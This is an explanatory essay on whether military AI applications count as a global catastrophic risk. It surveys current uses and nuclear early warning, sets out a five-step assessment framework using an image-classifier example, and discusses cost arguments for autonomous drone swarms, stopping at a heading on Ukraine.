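# Does military AI count as a global catastrophic risk? How to judge each application

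## Military uses of AI and the nuclear background

Military AI means any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, from logistics and training to intelligence, command and weapons. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of enormous loss of life or value across much of the world, and the thresholds in use start at one million deaths. Whether military AI counts as one, alongside nuclear war and pandemics, is a fairly new question. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, a chapter by Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), addressed it directly. Arms-control institutes and charitable foundations have since taken up the question too.

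It is hard to say whether military AI as a whole counts as a global catastrophic risk, because the term covers very different programs. One program predicts when a truck's gearbox will wear out, and its failure might leave an army without some trucks for a week. Another helps an officer judge whether a radar track is a warhead, and it works alongside nuclear weapons, a single one of which could kill hundreds of thousands of people. Software that harms nobody directly may still change how a general interprets a crisis or how safe a rival government believes its missiles are. Governments also say the least about the systems closest to nuclear weapons.

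### The range of uses in 2026

Logistics and maintenance are the most straightforward military uses of AI. In the Gulf War of 1991, American planners scheduled transport and supplies with a program named DART. Maas and colleagues report a claim by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that DART alone repaid thirty years of investment in AI. According to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI* (2026), the US Air Force wants one AI interface for its Minuteman III nuclear missiles' maintenance data, which is now spread across 60 disconnected systems. That interface does not exist yet, but AI is already common in supply and personnel work. In Mitchell's *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (2026), Keith Hardiman, the Air Force's deputy chief information officer, calls AI a "critical force enabler" for both.

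The simplest example of AI in military training is an artificial opponent in a flight simulator. In a 2020 DARPA contest, a program that had learned by trial and reward beat a human F-16 pilot in all five simulated dogfights. Nobody publishes a count of such tools, but specialists have long expected most military AI to be used for logistics and training, with far less on the battlefield.

AI helps with parts of intelligence analysis, but people still work out what the findings mean. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) lists intelligence analysis among the Pentagon's main areas for adopting AI, along with planning, operations and back-office work, and reports that American forces used AI for it in the war with Iran. Paul Damchik, a senior adviser in Army intelligence, told the forum covered by Mitchell that automated analysis "doesn't exist today", but he was referring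 to interpreting the findings. He said that automated target recognition, in which software picks out military objects in sensor data, works well and has taken a great burden off analysts. AI also speeds up searches.

Militaries get targeting advice from decision-support systems, software that analyses information and recommends conclusions or actions to a human who decides. The best-known American one is Maven, which US forces used heavily against Iran. A newer tool consists of AI agents, programs that carry out chains of steps on their own, and is meant to give US commanders new target options within seconds (Tucker, 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*). Israel used a system called Lavender to identify Hamas targets in Gaza. Denise Garcia, a political scientist, writes in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence* that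 several countries now use decision-support systems on the battlefield.

In cyber operations, defensive uses of AI are easier to observe than offensive ones. Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon is introducing AI to help protect its nuclear command networks. In 2023, Maas and colleagues knew of no evidence that states were systematically deploying AI-enabled cyber weapons. States have good reason to hide these programmes, so even then this was weak evidence that they were not deploying such weapons systematically. Public sources do not make clear how widely states are using them in 2026.

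An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human choosing each one. Russia's Lancet, a drone that destroys its target by crashing into it, reportedly has this ability, and Russian forces have used it widely in Ukraine. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 AI-enabled weapons, vehicles and command systems with public documentation from 2019 to 2024. Fourteen of them, from seven countries, were already in service. That reveals little about their autonomy, because many of these machines can switch between remote control and independent operation, and outsiders can seldom tell which mode a crew chose. The US government expects to use more of them. In the autumn of 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to oversee drones and AI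 (Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*).

Missile warning in the United States is semi-automated. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains that machines detect and track possible launches, and human operators interpret what they see. The sensors already use simpler forms of AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*. More ambitious versions are planned or in development. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software to filter out false tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it was likely to be a missile. In September 2026 the Pentagon invited bids for a system that would combine video, satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports and display the results within five seconds, and preferably two (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon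 looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*). No such system was yet in service.

Nuclear command appears to use AI least. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, consider it clear that AI contributes to many nuclear command systems. They assume that it is used mostly for support work, such as predicting repairs, running training simulators and routine monitoring, and that it has little part in targeting, crisis advice or launch authority. Because these systems are secret, outsiders can do little more than assume. American policy is consistent with this assumption. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, promised to keep a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear use, meaning that a person must approve an action before the system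 carries it out (quoted in full in Hays 2026, *On the Precipice*).

### What machine learning changed

Weapons have been automated since at least the Second World War, when some torpedoes steered themselves towards the sound of a ship. In the late 1950s, a computer network named SAGE connected American warning radars with the centres that controlled fighters and anti-aircraft missiles (Cortino and Murphy, 2026, *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*). Dozens of navies now have guns that detect and shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for an order, because no sailor could react in time. A 2017 survey identified 49 weapon systems in service that could engage targets without a human operator's involvement.

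Most of the older machines follow rules that an engineer wrote. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the late 1980s, looks for radar emissions and dives at their source. It may hit the wrong radar, but anyone who knows the rule can predict what will set it off.

In machine learning, developers show a model many examples and adjust its internal numbers until its answers come out right, instead of writing the rules themselves. Such a model can recognise a tank in a blurred photograph, a task for which no one managed to write adequate rules. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe three weaknesses that armed forces accept in return. The model is opaque, so even its makers cannot fully trace why it produced one answer rather than another. It is brittle: a model that learned to recognise vehicles in forests may misidentify them in a desert, and performance can collapse over differences that a human would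 think irrelevant. It can also drift, becoming less accurate after deployment as conditions diverge from those it was trained on. Peacetime trials catch only some of these faults, because the conditions that expose them may first occur in a war.

Language models, which learn from large amounts of text, brought AI into staff work. An officer can ask a question in ordinary words and receive a summary, a list of options or a draft plan. By 2024 both the United States and China had demonstrated military versions, Defense Llama and ChatBIT. These models give advice, and bad advice is hard to tell from good advice until someone checks it. They also spread differently from weapons such as torpedoes. Simmons-Edler and colleagues stress that the gap between civilian and military AI has become small, so an advance in a commercial laboratory can reach a military headquarters without going through a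 weapons programme.

### Deterrence, second strike and early warning

Kristensen and Korda estimate that nine states held 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. Russia and the United States own almost 86 per cent of them. The main strategy behind these arsenals is deterrence, in which a state prevents an attack by making sure that any aggressor would suffer unacceptable damage in return.

A threat of nuclear retaliation deters an attacker only if the victim could still carry it out after a nuclear attack. This ability, called second-strike capability, depends on how many weapons would survive. A thousand warheads in silos whose positions the enemy knows could deter less than a hundred on submarines that it cannot find. The United States therefore spreads its weapons over land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, while Britain relies on submarines alone. When each of two rivals is confident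 of its second strike, neither gains by striking first. If one loses that confidence, it has a reason to act early in a crisis, and the other, knowing this, has a reason to act even earlier.

Nuclear weapons that survive an attack are useless unless someone can order their use. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of sensors, links, people and procedures that a state uses to detect an attack and to order or prevent nuclear use. The American system has more than 250 components. Satellites and radars supply the data, and command posts on the ground and in aircraft bring the president and military advisers together. Cables, radio and satellite links carry orders to missile crews, submarines and bombers. Much of the system dates from the Cold War, and Cortino and Murphy describe it as a patchwork that grew over decades without an overall design.

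The US nuclear command and control system has to satisfy what American officials call the always/never rule. A launch order from the president must always get through, even during an attack, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without that order. These requirements conflict. Extra locks and confirmations help prevent unauthorised use but add points at which a genuine order could fail. Anything that makes launch faster and more certain leaves fewer chances to stop a mistaken order.

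Decision-makers have only as much time as early warning gives them. Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of a rocket within minutes of lift-off. Ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain then track the missile, providing a second observation by different physical means. A land-based missile can reach another continent in under thirty minutes. To launch a response before the attack arrives, officials must detect the attack, assess it, confer with the president, transmit an order and carry out the launch within that time.

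Some states plan to launch on warning, which means firing when their sensors report an attack, before the incoming missiles land. Launch under attack is similar but generally requires firmer evidence that an attack is in progress. A government that expects the first wave to destroy its silos, or its ability to give orders, can preserve its second-strike capability, and so its deterrent, by launching while it still can. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) treats both postures as destabilising and warns that fear of falling behind in AI could push a state towards them. Under either posture, leaders must decide from sensor data before any explosion has confirmed the attack, which makes a false alarm far more dangerous than it would be for a state that waits.

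Between 2,100 and 2,200 nuclear warheads are on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American. China has traditionally stored its warheads apart from its missiles, but that may be changing. The US Defense Department assessed in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into new silo fields, and China is also developing an early-warning system. Kristensen and Korda think that China may now deploy a small number of warheads, and they interpret the loaded silos and the early-warning system as an attempt to strengthen its second-strike capability.

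### How researchers on catastrophe came to the question

Computer scientists worried about software in nuclear command during the Cold War. Alan Borning argued in the late 1980s that the consequences of nuclear war made it necessary to ask whether computers could do the jobs that planners gave them. Researchers in the later field of global catastrophic risk instead focused their AI work on future systems with general abilities equal or superior to a human's, and on whether people could control them. When they studied armed forces, it was mostly to see what AI developers might learn from how states had kept scientific secrets, run giant weapons projects or agreed on arms control.

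One exception was Turchin and Denkenberger's *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, though it still focused on a future machine, treating military AI as something a self-improving AI would come to pursue whatever its final aims. Another was Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, written for philanthropists in 2022, which called the risks of AI-enabled warfare under-studied and under-funded.

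The 2023 chapter covered the military systems themselves, those in use or likely to be soon. Maas and colleagues examined at length whether swarms of autonomous weapons could carry out mass attacks and how AI might affect the chance of nuclear war. They noted that killer robots had drawn far more public and scholarly attention than any other military use of AI.

Interest has grown since then. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) draws on workshops with more than 300 participants and covers military integration, nuclear risk, biology and cyber operations. Its funder, the Future of Life Institute, has campaigned against autonomous weapons, though the views in the report are the authors' own. Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that AI safety researchers and military ethicists have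 both underestimated the catastrophic potential of AI agents built for cyber attack. They also fault the safety researchers for describing loss of control vaguely.

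## How to decide whether an application counts

Vague terms cause much of the disagreement about military AI and catastrophe. Two analysts can agree on every fact about a system and still give opposite answers because one defines a catastrophe as a million deaths and the other as a billion. Or one may ask whether the system could kill people itself, and the other whether it could make nuclear war more likely. Analysts can avoid most of this confusion by taking five steps in order: setting the threshold for a catastrophe, deciding what "counts" means, describing the system in its setting, tracing a pathway from the system to the catastrophe, and comparing the result with the baseline, the level of risk without the AI.

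Suppose an army buys an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, for two jobs. In repair depots, it checks photographs of truck engines for parts that look worn. In a warning centre, it checks infrared satellite images for heat sources that look like missiles. Engineers have trained it separately for each job, and it makes mistakes equally often in both. It seems more dangerous in the warning centre, but that impression is not enough to decide whether either use counts as a global catastrophic risk.

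### Step one: fix the threshold

The Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an early collection of essays edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, gives a rough range for how much harm a disaster must do to count as a global catastrophe. A disaster that causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage is too small. One that causes 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage is large enough, even if some region escapes unharmed. Bostrom and Ćirković saw no need to choose an exact threshold in between.

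The gap between definitions hardly matters for most dangers in this field, because the disasters that researchers study would kill hundreds of millions of people. Maas and colleagues point out that an attack with weapons might instead kill hundreds of thousands or a few million, the range where the definitions are least clear. They therefore define a global catastrophe as at least one million deaths, in several regions of the world, within minutes to several years. The deaths must come from one event or a series of directly connected events. By this definition, autonomous drones could kill a million people over thirty years of unrelated wars without causing a global catastrophe.

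Other researchers set the threshold as a share of the world's population. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, require the loss of 25 per cent of humanity together with severe disruption of critical systems such as the food supply. They use "global decimation risk" for a loss of 10 per cent. They chose these figures because humanity has lost 10 per cent of its population before but never 25 per cent, and they admit that both are partly arbitrary. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks* also mentions 10 per cent, but includes people who are seriously harmed as well as those who die. With more than eight billion people alive, 10 per cent means over 800 million and 25 per cent over two billion.

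Some definitions set no numerical threshold. Baum (2024), in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, lists several that depend on damage to the systems that keep societies going. The U.S. Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which ordered a federal assessment of such risks, similarly covers events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale" (U.S. Code, 2022). The act's separate definition of a catastrophic threat is wider, since the destruction of critical infrastructure can be enough. Its examples include nuclear war and emerging technologies, but readers have to judge how much harm is significant.

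The choice of threshold can decide the verdict. Imagine an attack that kills 1.5 million people in two regions of the world.

| Threshold | Is the attack a global catastrophe? |
|---|---|
| One million deaths in several regions | Yes on deaths, doubtful on regions |
| Somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million deaths | Undecided, unless the damage reaches 10 trillion dollars |
| 10 per cent of humanity | No, by a factor of more than 500 |
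| 25 per cent of humanity | No, by a factor of more than 1,000 |
| Significant harm to civilisation worldwide | Open to argument |

If a few thousand of those deaths had happened on a third continent, most of the doubt in the top row would disappear, even though the attack would be no worse.

Even nuclear war does not easily meet every threshold. According to figures that Maas and colleagues quote, the American war plan of 1962 would have killed about 285 million people in the targeted countries. That is far more than 10 million, but only about 3.5 per cent of today's population. A war on that scale would reach 10 per cent only if famine followed, and some scientists dispute the models in which smoke from burning cities cools the climate and ruins harvests. The same classifier in the warning centre could therefore meet a threshold of one million deaths but not one of 25 per cent of humanity.

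The lowest threshold is a sensible place to start. If an application could neither kill a million people nor do trillions of dollars of damage, even by contributing to a larger disaster, it has little claim to being a global catastrophic risk under any numerical definition, and the assessment can end there. If it could do either, the assessment should record the highest threshold the application could reach.

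Someone who sets the threshold for a catastrophe after assessing an application can make almost any application pass or fail. The usual sign of this is the word "catastrophic" with no number attached. It is also a mistake to combine a probability based on one definition with a death toll based on another. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the economist Ezra Karger described a forecasting project that defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. Those forecasts would understate the probability of a disaster that kills one million people.

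### Step two: direct cause or contributor

An application is a direct cause if its own effects could reach the threshold. It is a contributor if it makes a catastrophe from another source, such as nuclear war, more likely or more severe. The image classifier only sorts pictures, so in either of its uses it could count as a contributor but not as a direct cause.

The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "existential risk factor" for a situation or event that may not itself destroy humanity's future but makes that outcome more likely, or leaves people less able to respond to it. A war between great powers is the standard example, because it could push governments to use nuclear or biological weapons. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) applied the idea to AI systems that already existed or were in development. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen drew a diagram of causal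 links from these systems to nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and other dangers. In one chain, an AI arms race turns military and makes a nuclear first strike more likely.

This approach counts too much, because almost everything contributes to some risk. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram also includes the carbon dioxide from training AI models, and they cite an estimate of 300 tonnes for a single language model. Those emissions add to climate change, but they are only about one part in a hundred million of the tens of billions of tonnes the world emits each year. By similar reasoning, the classifier in the truck depot contributes to the risk of nuclear war. If it misses enough worn parts, an army may lose a battle because it has too few working trucks, and a government that is losing may use its nuclear weapons.

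The contributor sense is useful only with a minimum size, and Baum's paper on climate change supplies the formal argument for one. Let *S* be the severity of a possible event and *S*<sub>T</sub> the threshold for a global catastrophe. By the usual definition, the event is a global catastrophic risk if there is any chance at all that *S* exceeds *S*<sub>T</sub>. In many common probability distributions, including the bell curve, severity has no upper limit, so anything they describe will qualify. Baum regards a risk as trivial if it qualifies only through some tiny probability, and adds a further condition:

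P(*S* > *S*<sub>T</sub>) ≥ *P*<sub>min</sub>

Here *P*<sub>min</sub> is the smallest probability worth taking seriously. A judge can assess an application that contributes to a catastrophe the same way, by asking whether the probability it adds is above a stated minimum. That minimum can't be calculated, because it depends on what else deserves attention. Baum suggests that when several global risks have substantial probabilities, it may be reasonable to ignore others that are many orders of magnitude less likely.

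Baum also argues that uncertainty strengthens the case for counting a risk, because a wide range of possible outcomes is more likely to extend past the threshold. On this view, people should treat something as a global catastrophic risk until they can show that it exceeds the threshold only in trivially rare scenarios, if at all. This rule is hard to apply to secret military programmes, because outsiders know so little about them that nearly every one would count, and the label would no longer help anyone choose between them.

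Kemp and colleagues set a minimum for what counts as a threat. They use "risk" for the probability of a global catastrophe and "threat" for a "plausible and significant contributor" to it, though they concede that these words are ambiguous. Kemp (2023) argues that "Is climate change an existential threat?" is not a sensible question, partly because climate change is hard to separate from other ecological pressures. Nuclear war also has several causes at once, so asking how much a military application adds to the risk is more useful than asking whether it would be the only cause.

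Twenty applications that each fall just below the minimum could add up to a serious risk, so a judge should assess systems together when they feed the same decision.

People often switch from one sense of "counts" to the other partway through an argument. They show that an application could contribute to nuclear war, then conclude that AI could kill millions, even though nuclear warheads would cause all the deaths in that scenario. Others dismiss a system because it is unarmed, but by that rule, no radar or computer in nuclear command would count either.

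### Step three: describe the system in its setting

A technology's name reveals little about its risk. Garcia (2025), in *AI in military decision-making*, treats that whole field as a global catastrophic risk, but she considers its use in nuclear command the most serious long-term danger. The Federation of American Scientists found in its workshops that the risk comes from how AI tools interact with the institutions and infrastructure around them. Anyone judging an application therefore needs a description of the particular system and its surroundings. Seven questions cover most of that description.

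| Question | Truck engines | Missile warning |
|---|---|---|
| What does it do? | Marks worn parts | Marks possible missiles |
| What authority does it have? | Adds an engine to a mechanic's list | Puts an alert on an officer's screen |
| What is it connected to? | Repair schedules and parts orders | Command posts and, through them, the president |
| How fast must people respond? | Within days | Within minutes |
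| Can many copies fail together? | Every depot may miss the same fault | Several sensors may report the same false missile |
| Who might want to fool it? | Few people | A rival state, or someone who wants to start a war |
| What check remains? | A mechanic opens the engine | Officers consult other sensors and other sources |

A system's authority on paper can differ from its authority in practice. The classifier only gives advice, both on paper and in practice. But *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) describes a chain in which software does everything from processing the sensor data to giving a national leader a confident recommendation. A human is still in the loop but knows only what the software has reported. People also tend to trust a machine's output too much, which psychologists call automation bias. Lin notes that it is unclear whether the American promise of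 a human in the loop covers the assessment of warning data, where the classifier would be used, or only the decision to launch.

Shared flaws are dangerous because people treat agreement as confirmation. American officers check missile warnings from satellites against radar. If closely related models interpreted both kinds of data, one flaw could cause the same false alarm in both, and the officers might think they had two independent observations.

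An adversary can also cause errors that would never occur by chance. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, explain that an attacker can design an input that reliably makes a trained model misclassify an image. When they wrote, years of research had produced no robust defence. Equal error rates in peacetime tests are therefore weak evidence of how the two uses would compare in a crisis, because an adversary has little reason to disguise a worn fan belt.

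The remaining check must use information that the software has not already processed. In November 1979 someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into an American nuclear command computer, causing a false alarm. Lin argues that an AI that combined all the warning data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because a realistic training tape contains exactly the data that an attack would produce. Only someone who could look beyond that data would have recognised the mistake. The argument is convincing for software that takes its data from the contaminated computer. Software connected directly to the satellites and radars would never have received the tape, so an assessment needs to establish exactly what the software is connected to.

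The setting also includes the country's nuclear forces. Lin points out that if the United States gave up its silo-based missiles, it would have less reason to launch on warning. The same classifier would therefore probably add less risk in Britain, whose nuclear force is entirely submarine-based, than in the United States.

Lin offers a checklist for AI in nuclear forces. An application is less risky if mistakes have minor consequences, if companies already use something similar, if people have time to review the output, if they can compare it with a clear right answer, if the rest of the system works without it, and if people can limit the damage when it fails. Inspecting truck engines meets all six conditions. Missile warning fails the conditions on consequences and review time. It also partly fails the condition on a clear right answer, because test launches can show whether a classifier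 recognises a missile, but there have been hardly any real attacks to show whether it recognises an attack.

Lin recommends counting the conditions an application meets, since there is no common scale for weighing them. This works well enough for a first sorting, but it could mislead in a close case. An application might meet five conditions and fail only the one about the consequences of a mistake, because a mistake could cause a nuclear war.

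At this step, people tend to assess the algorithm and overlook what it is used for. Phrases such as "it is only image recognition" or "it is only decision support" are signs of this error. One test is to replace "missile" with "truck engine" throughout the description. If the description still seems accurate, it has left out the setting in which the algorithm is used.

### Step four: trace the pathway

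A pathway is the chain of events from a system's use or failure to a catastrophe. An assessment should state who does what at each step, and why. In the warning centre, one pathway begins when the classifier misidentifies a harmless heat source as a group of missiles. An officer with only minutes to decide reports an attack. Radar data does not disprove the report in time, and the president orders a launch before the supposed warheads can land. The other state then detects real missiles and fires back.

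Escalation is a conflict's growth in scope or violence. Maas and colleagues use a typology of escalation by James Johnson, a scholar of AI and nuclear strategy. In intentional escalation, a state knowingly escalates for strategic gain, for example because it believes a first strike would succeed. Johnson divides unintentional escalation into three types. In inadvertent escalation, a state uses weapons by mistake because its information is wrong. In accidental escalation, human, machine and organisational failures combine to cause nuclear escalation without a deliberate and properly informed decision to launch. In catalytic escalation, a third party sets off a war between two others by interfering with one side's nuclear command system.

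The classifier could contribute to all four types of escalation. The false alarm described above is inadvertent escalation. It would be catalytic if a third country's agents had fed the false images to the classifier, and accidental if confused crews launched missiles without a valid order. Looking only for malfunctions would miss intentional escalation, which could happen because the classifier works well. If it became very good at finding a rival's missile launchers, its owner might be tempted to destroy them first.

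Inadvertent and accidental escalation can overlap. A president who orders a launch because of a faulty computer acts deliberately but without proper information, which fits both definitions. In such a case, someone judging the application can ask what would have prevented the launch. Better information guards against a mistaken decision, while locks and confirmation procedures guard against a launch that nobody properly decided on.

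Avin and Amadae also distinguish pathways by where they start. First-order effects come from putting new technology into nuclear command and weapon-delivery systems. Higher-order effects come from putting it into more peripheral systems, such as satellites that relay images or simulators that planners use to test strategies. Engineers protect the core systems well and hesitate to use machine learning in them, so it is more likely to appear in peripheral ones. Some peripheral systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. These receive less security scrutiny than purely nuclear systems, and an attacker may not realise that the victim will see an attack on them as an attack on its nuclear forces.

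Higher-order effects can change whether the truck classifier counts. Some states carry nuclear missiles on large road vehicles, whose ability to move and hide is part of the state's second-strike capability. If the depot's classifier also inspected those vehicles' engines, a flaw repeated in every depot could immobilise many launchers in the same week. A rival might see a chance to strike first if it knew of the flaw, and would have good reason to cause the flaw if it could. The software and pictures would be much the same as for trucks carrying food and fuel, but the system would now be connected to nuclear war.

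A connection does not show that the effect is large. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* pairs each pathway with questions that would settle how plausible or large it is, and its author thinks the people who propose these effects overrate some of them. Someone assessing the missile vehicles would want to know how many launchers depend on the classifier, how soon a mechanic would notice the fault, whether the rival could learn of it in time, and whether the state has submarines that could retaliate anyway. If the submarines are secure, the pathway is weak even if many vehicles break down.

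Weak pathways often rest on phrases such as "could spiral out of control". They describe tension rising, the conflict spreading and missiles being launched without saying who decides to do any of it. Adding detail does not by itself make a pathway stronger, because every extra step that must happen makes the whole pathway less likely, even though the longer story may feel more convincing.

It is also a mistake to rule out a system because nobody can describe a complete pathway from it to catastrophe. Avin and Amadae admit that it is hard to trace a path from a compromised peripheral system to an unauthorised launch, and that much of the relevant information is secret. An assessor who lacks that information should record the missing link as unknown rather than conclude that no pathway exists.

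### Step five: compare with the baseline

The baseline includes the risk from the people or older machines that the AI replaces. In missile warning, that risk is well above zero. The false alarm of 1979 happened without machine learning, and Maas and colleagues note many other close calls during the Cold War. A classifier that sometimes raises false alarms may still be an improvement if the crew and software it replaces raised more.

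This comparison has to cover rare failures as well as average performance, because rare failures matter most for a global catastrophic risk. Kemp and colleagues describe a parallel from climate policy. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight might make the typical outcome better than the warming it offsets, but make the worst outcome worse, because temperatures would jump if the spraying suddenly stopped. Similarly, a classifier could make fewer mistakes than people on ordinary days but fail badly on a rare combination of weather, sensor faults and enemy deception.

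Adding a safeguard does not always make a system safer either. Maas and colleagues draw on normal accident theory, which holds that serious accidents are inevitable in sufficiently complicated systems. An extra automatic check makes the system more complex and harder to understand, and operators may become less careful because they rely on it. Anyone judging the classifier therefore has to compare the entire warning system with and without it, including how the crew behaves. A government that trusts its new warning system might also become more willing to launch before an attack lands, which could cancel out the benefit of fewer false alarms.

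Some applications could reduce the risk. Lin suggests that AI could help control access to nuclear weapons by recognising authorised people, even by the way they walk, and by flagging signs that someone with access has become unreliable for a human to review. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen acknowledge that AI could help people address existential risks, but they deliberately leave the net effect out of their paper. Their diagram shows where AI could add risk, which is not enough on its own to conclude that the total has risen.

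A fair comparison is with what the armed forces would realistically do without the application. A faulty one usually leaves out an alternative. For example, a critic might report the classifier's error rate but not that of the officers who did the job before, or a supplier might compare its product with tired officers and ignore the option of hiring more.

Without the classifier, a mechanic would inspect the ordinary trucks and miss some worn parts anyway, and the classifier's effect on the chance of a global catastrophe is far below any sensible minimum. The vehicles that carry nuclear missiles need a separate assessment. In the warning centre, the answer depends largely on what the army lets the classifier do. If it can raise an alarm that nobody has time to check, it could plausibly add enough risk to count as a contributor. If it can only prompt officers to recheck an alarm from the existing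 system, it may prevent a mistaken launch, though it could also delay the response to a real attack.

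## Autonomous weapons and the scale of killing

Most military AI could only contribute to a catastrophe, because it sorts data or gives advice. An autonomous weapon kills people itself, which makes it the strongest candidate for a direct cause. To pass even the lowest threshold, such weapons would have to kill a million people across several regions within a few years. When researchers first debated whether this was possible, armies owned very few attack drones. The war in Ukraine has since produced figures on drone production, prices and hit rates that change parts of the argument.

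### Which autonomous weapons could kill at scale

Anthony Aguirre, who writes for the Future of Life Institute, sorts autonomous weapons by what they attack in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*. Anti-personnel weapons target people, a second group targets crewed vehicles and military installations, and a third targets missiles or other autonomous weapons. Aguirre worries most about anti-personnel weapons.

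A thousand anti-missile guns on ships would not enable a navy to kill a million people. Anti-vehicle weapons are deadlier, but the number of vehicles limits how many people they can kill. If an army had 5,000 tanks, destroying all of them would kill at most about 20,000 crew members, and Aguirre expects armies to replace crewed vehicles with unmanned ones if such weapons become very effective.

A weapon's mobility matters as well as its target. Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, describes a gun turret on the Antarctic ice that picks its own targets. The turret threatens almost nobody while it is fixed in place, but it could reach a research station if it had wheels. An autonomous weapon is therefore a serious candidate for directly causing a global catastrophe only if it is mobile, it targets people, and an army can buy it in very large numbers.

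### Aguirre's argument from cost

With rifles, tanks and aircraft, the number of deaths rises roughly in line with the number of people who take part in the killing. Aguirre thinks this doesn't hold for autonomous weapons, because someone who wants to kill twice as many people can buy twice as many weapons without recruiting or persuading anyone. He defines a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person cause many deaths with very little support, and some anti-personnel weapons would easily meet that definition.

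He supports this with a short calculation about "slaughterbots", small drones that find and kill individuals, named after a film that his institute released in 2017. He supposes that mass production could bring the price down to $100 each, that half of them succeed, and that delivering them doubles the cost. If *c* is the price of a weapon, *d* the multiplier for delivery and *p* the share of weapons that kill someone, then

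cost per death = *c* × *d* / *p* = $100 × 2 / 0.5 = $400

At that rate, 100,000 deaths would require 200,000 drones and cost $40 million. Aguirre compares this with a nuclear strike on a large city, which could kill a few hundred thousand people. The warhead costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and the programme to develop it costs billions.

On his figures, killing one million people would take two million drones costing $400 million. Killing ten million would take 20 million drones costing $4 billion, which is less than one per cent of annual US defence spending.

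Aguirre also argues that governments would be more willing to use autonomous weapons than nuclear ones. Autonomous weapons would leave buildings and farmland intact, so an attacker could occupy the territory. They could also pick out people by uniform, ethnic group or identity, which might ease the attacker's conscience. He accepts that the same precision would let a more responsible army spare children and the wounded.

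All three numbers in the calculation are assumptions about near-future technology. The calculation also assumes that the last drone is as likely to kill as the first, although people under attack hide and their governments look for defences.

### Weapons of mass destruction, but a poor deterrent

Kallenborn used a different argument to reach a similar conclusion about drone swarms, in which many drones coordinate to pursue a shared objective. He argued that armed swarms that move and choose targets without human control are weapons of mass destruction, mainly because a swarm can exceed any casualty threshold if its owner adds enough drones. He also thought that software would be unable to tell soldiers from civilians reliably in the near term, so these swarms would kill as indiscriminately as chemical or nuclear weapons. He conceded that they lack the unusual ways of killing, such as disease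 or radiation, that distinguish older weapons of mass destruction.

The threshold for a weapon of mass destruction is much lower than the threshold for a global catastrophic risk. In a shorter article for the Modern War Institute, Kallenborn mentions one or two thousand casualties as possible thresholds for mass destruction. A million deaths is at least 500 times as many.

He expected swarms to be very effective against infantry and crowds of civilians but poor as a strategic deterrent. A deterrent has to work reliably, and a defender has many ways to stop drones, including guns, lasers, jamming and simple nets. There are far fewer defences against a nuclear explosion. In 2020 he cited a count of 537 counter-drone systems on the market, though he considered their effectiveness uncertain.

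This could mean either that states will never build swarms on the scale of a nuclear arsenal or that they will build far more drones than they need. Turchin writes in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* that the Soviet Union built roughly 100 times the nuclear weapons it needed to do unacceptable damage, because it expected to lose most of them before they reached their targets. A state that wanted to deter its enemies with unreliable drones might do the same.

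Turchin set out conditions under which drone swarms could become a global catastrophic risk:

- Each drone costs less than $10, and perhaps less than $1.
- The drones can travel more than 1,000 kilometres, possibly with help from larger ones.
- They can get through defences, and they outnumber the targets that those defences protect.
- Intense conflict, an arms race, a cyberattack or a mistaken command leads to the use of huge arsenals against civilians.
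- AI far more capable than humans does not arrive first.

The last condition concerns which danger comes first, not how deadly drones are. Turchin put the chance of human extinction from drones at about one per cent, without specifying a time period. He thought drones were much more likely to contribute to a catastrophe in a world war, alongside nuclear and biological weapons.

Turchin's price condition is far too strict for a threshold of one million deaths. He was asking what it would take to kill everyone with drones, and he assumed a population of about 10 billion and guessed that no superpower would spend more than $100 billion on such a weapon. That gives $10 a drone. At Aguirre's figure of $400 a death, a state could kill 250 million people with the same budget. Maas and colleagues cite Turchin's one-dollar figure when they consider how cheap drones must become, but drones could reach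 their threshold of a million deaths at a much higher price.

### The production argument after Ukraine

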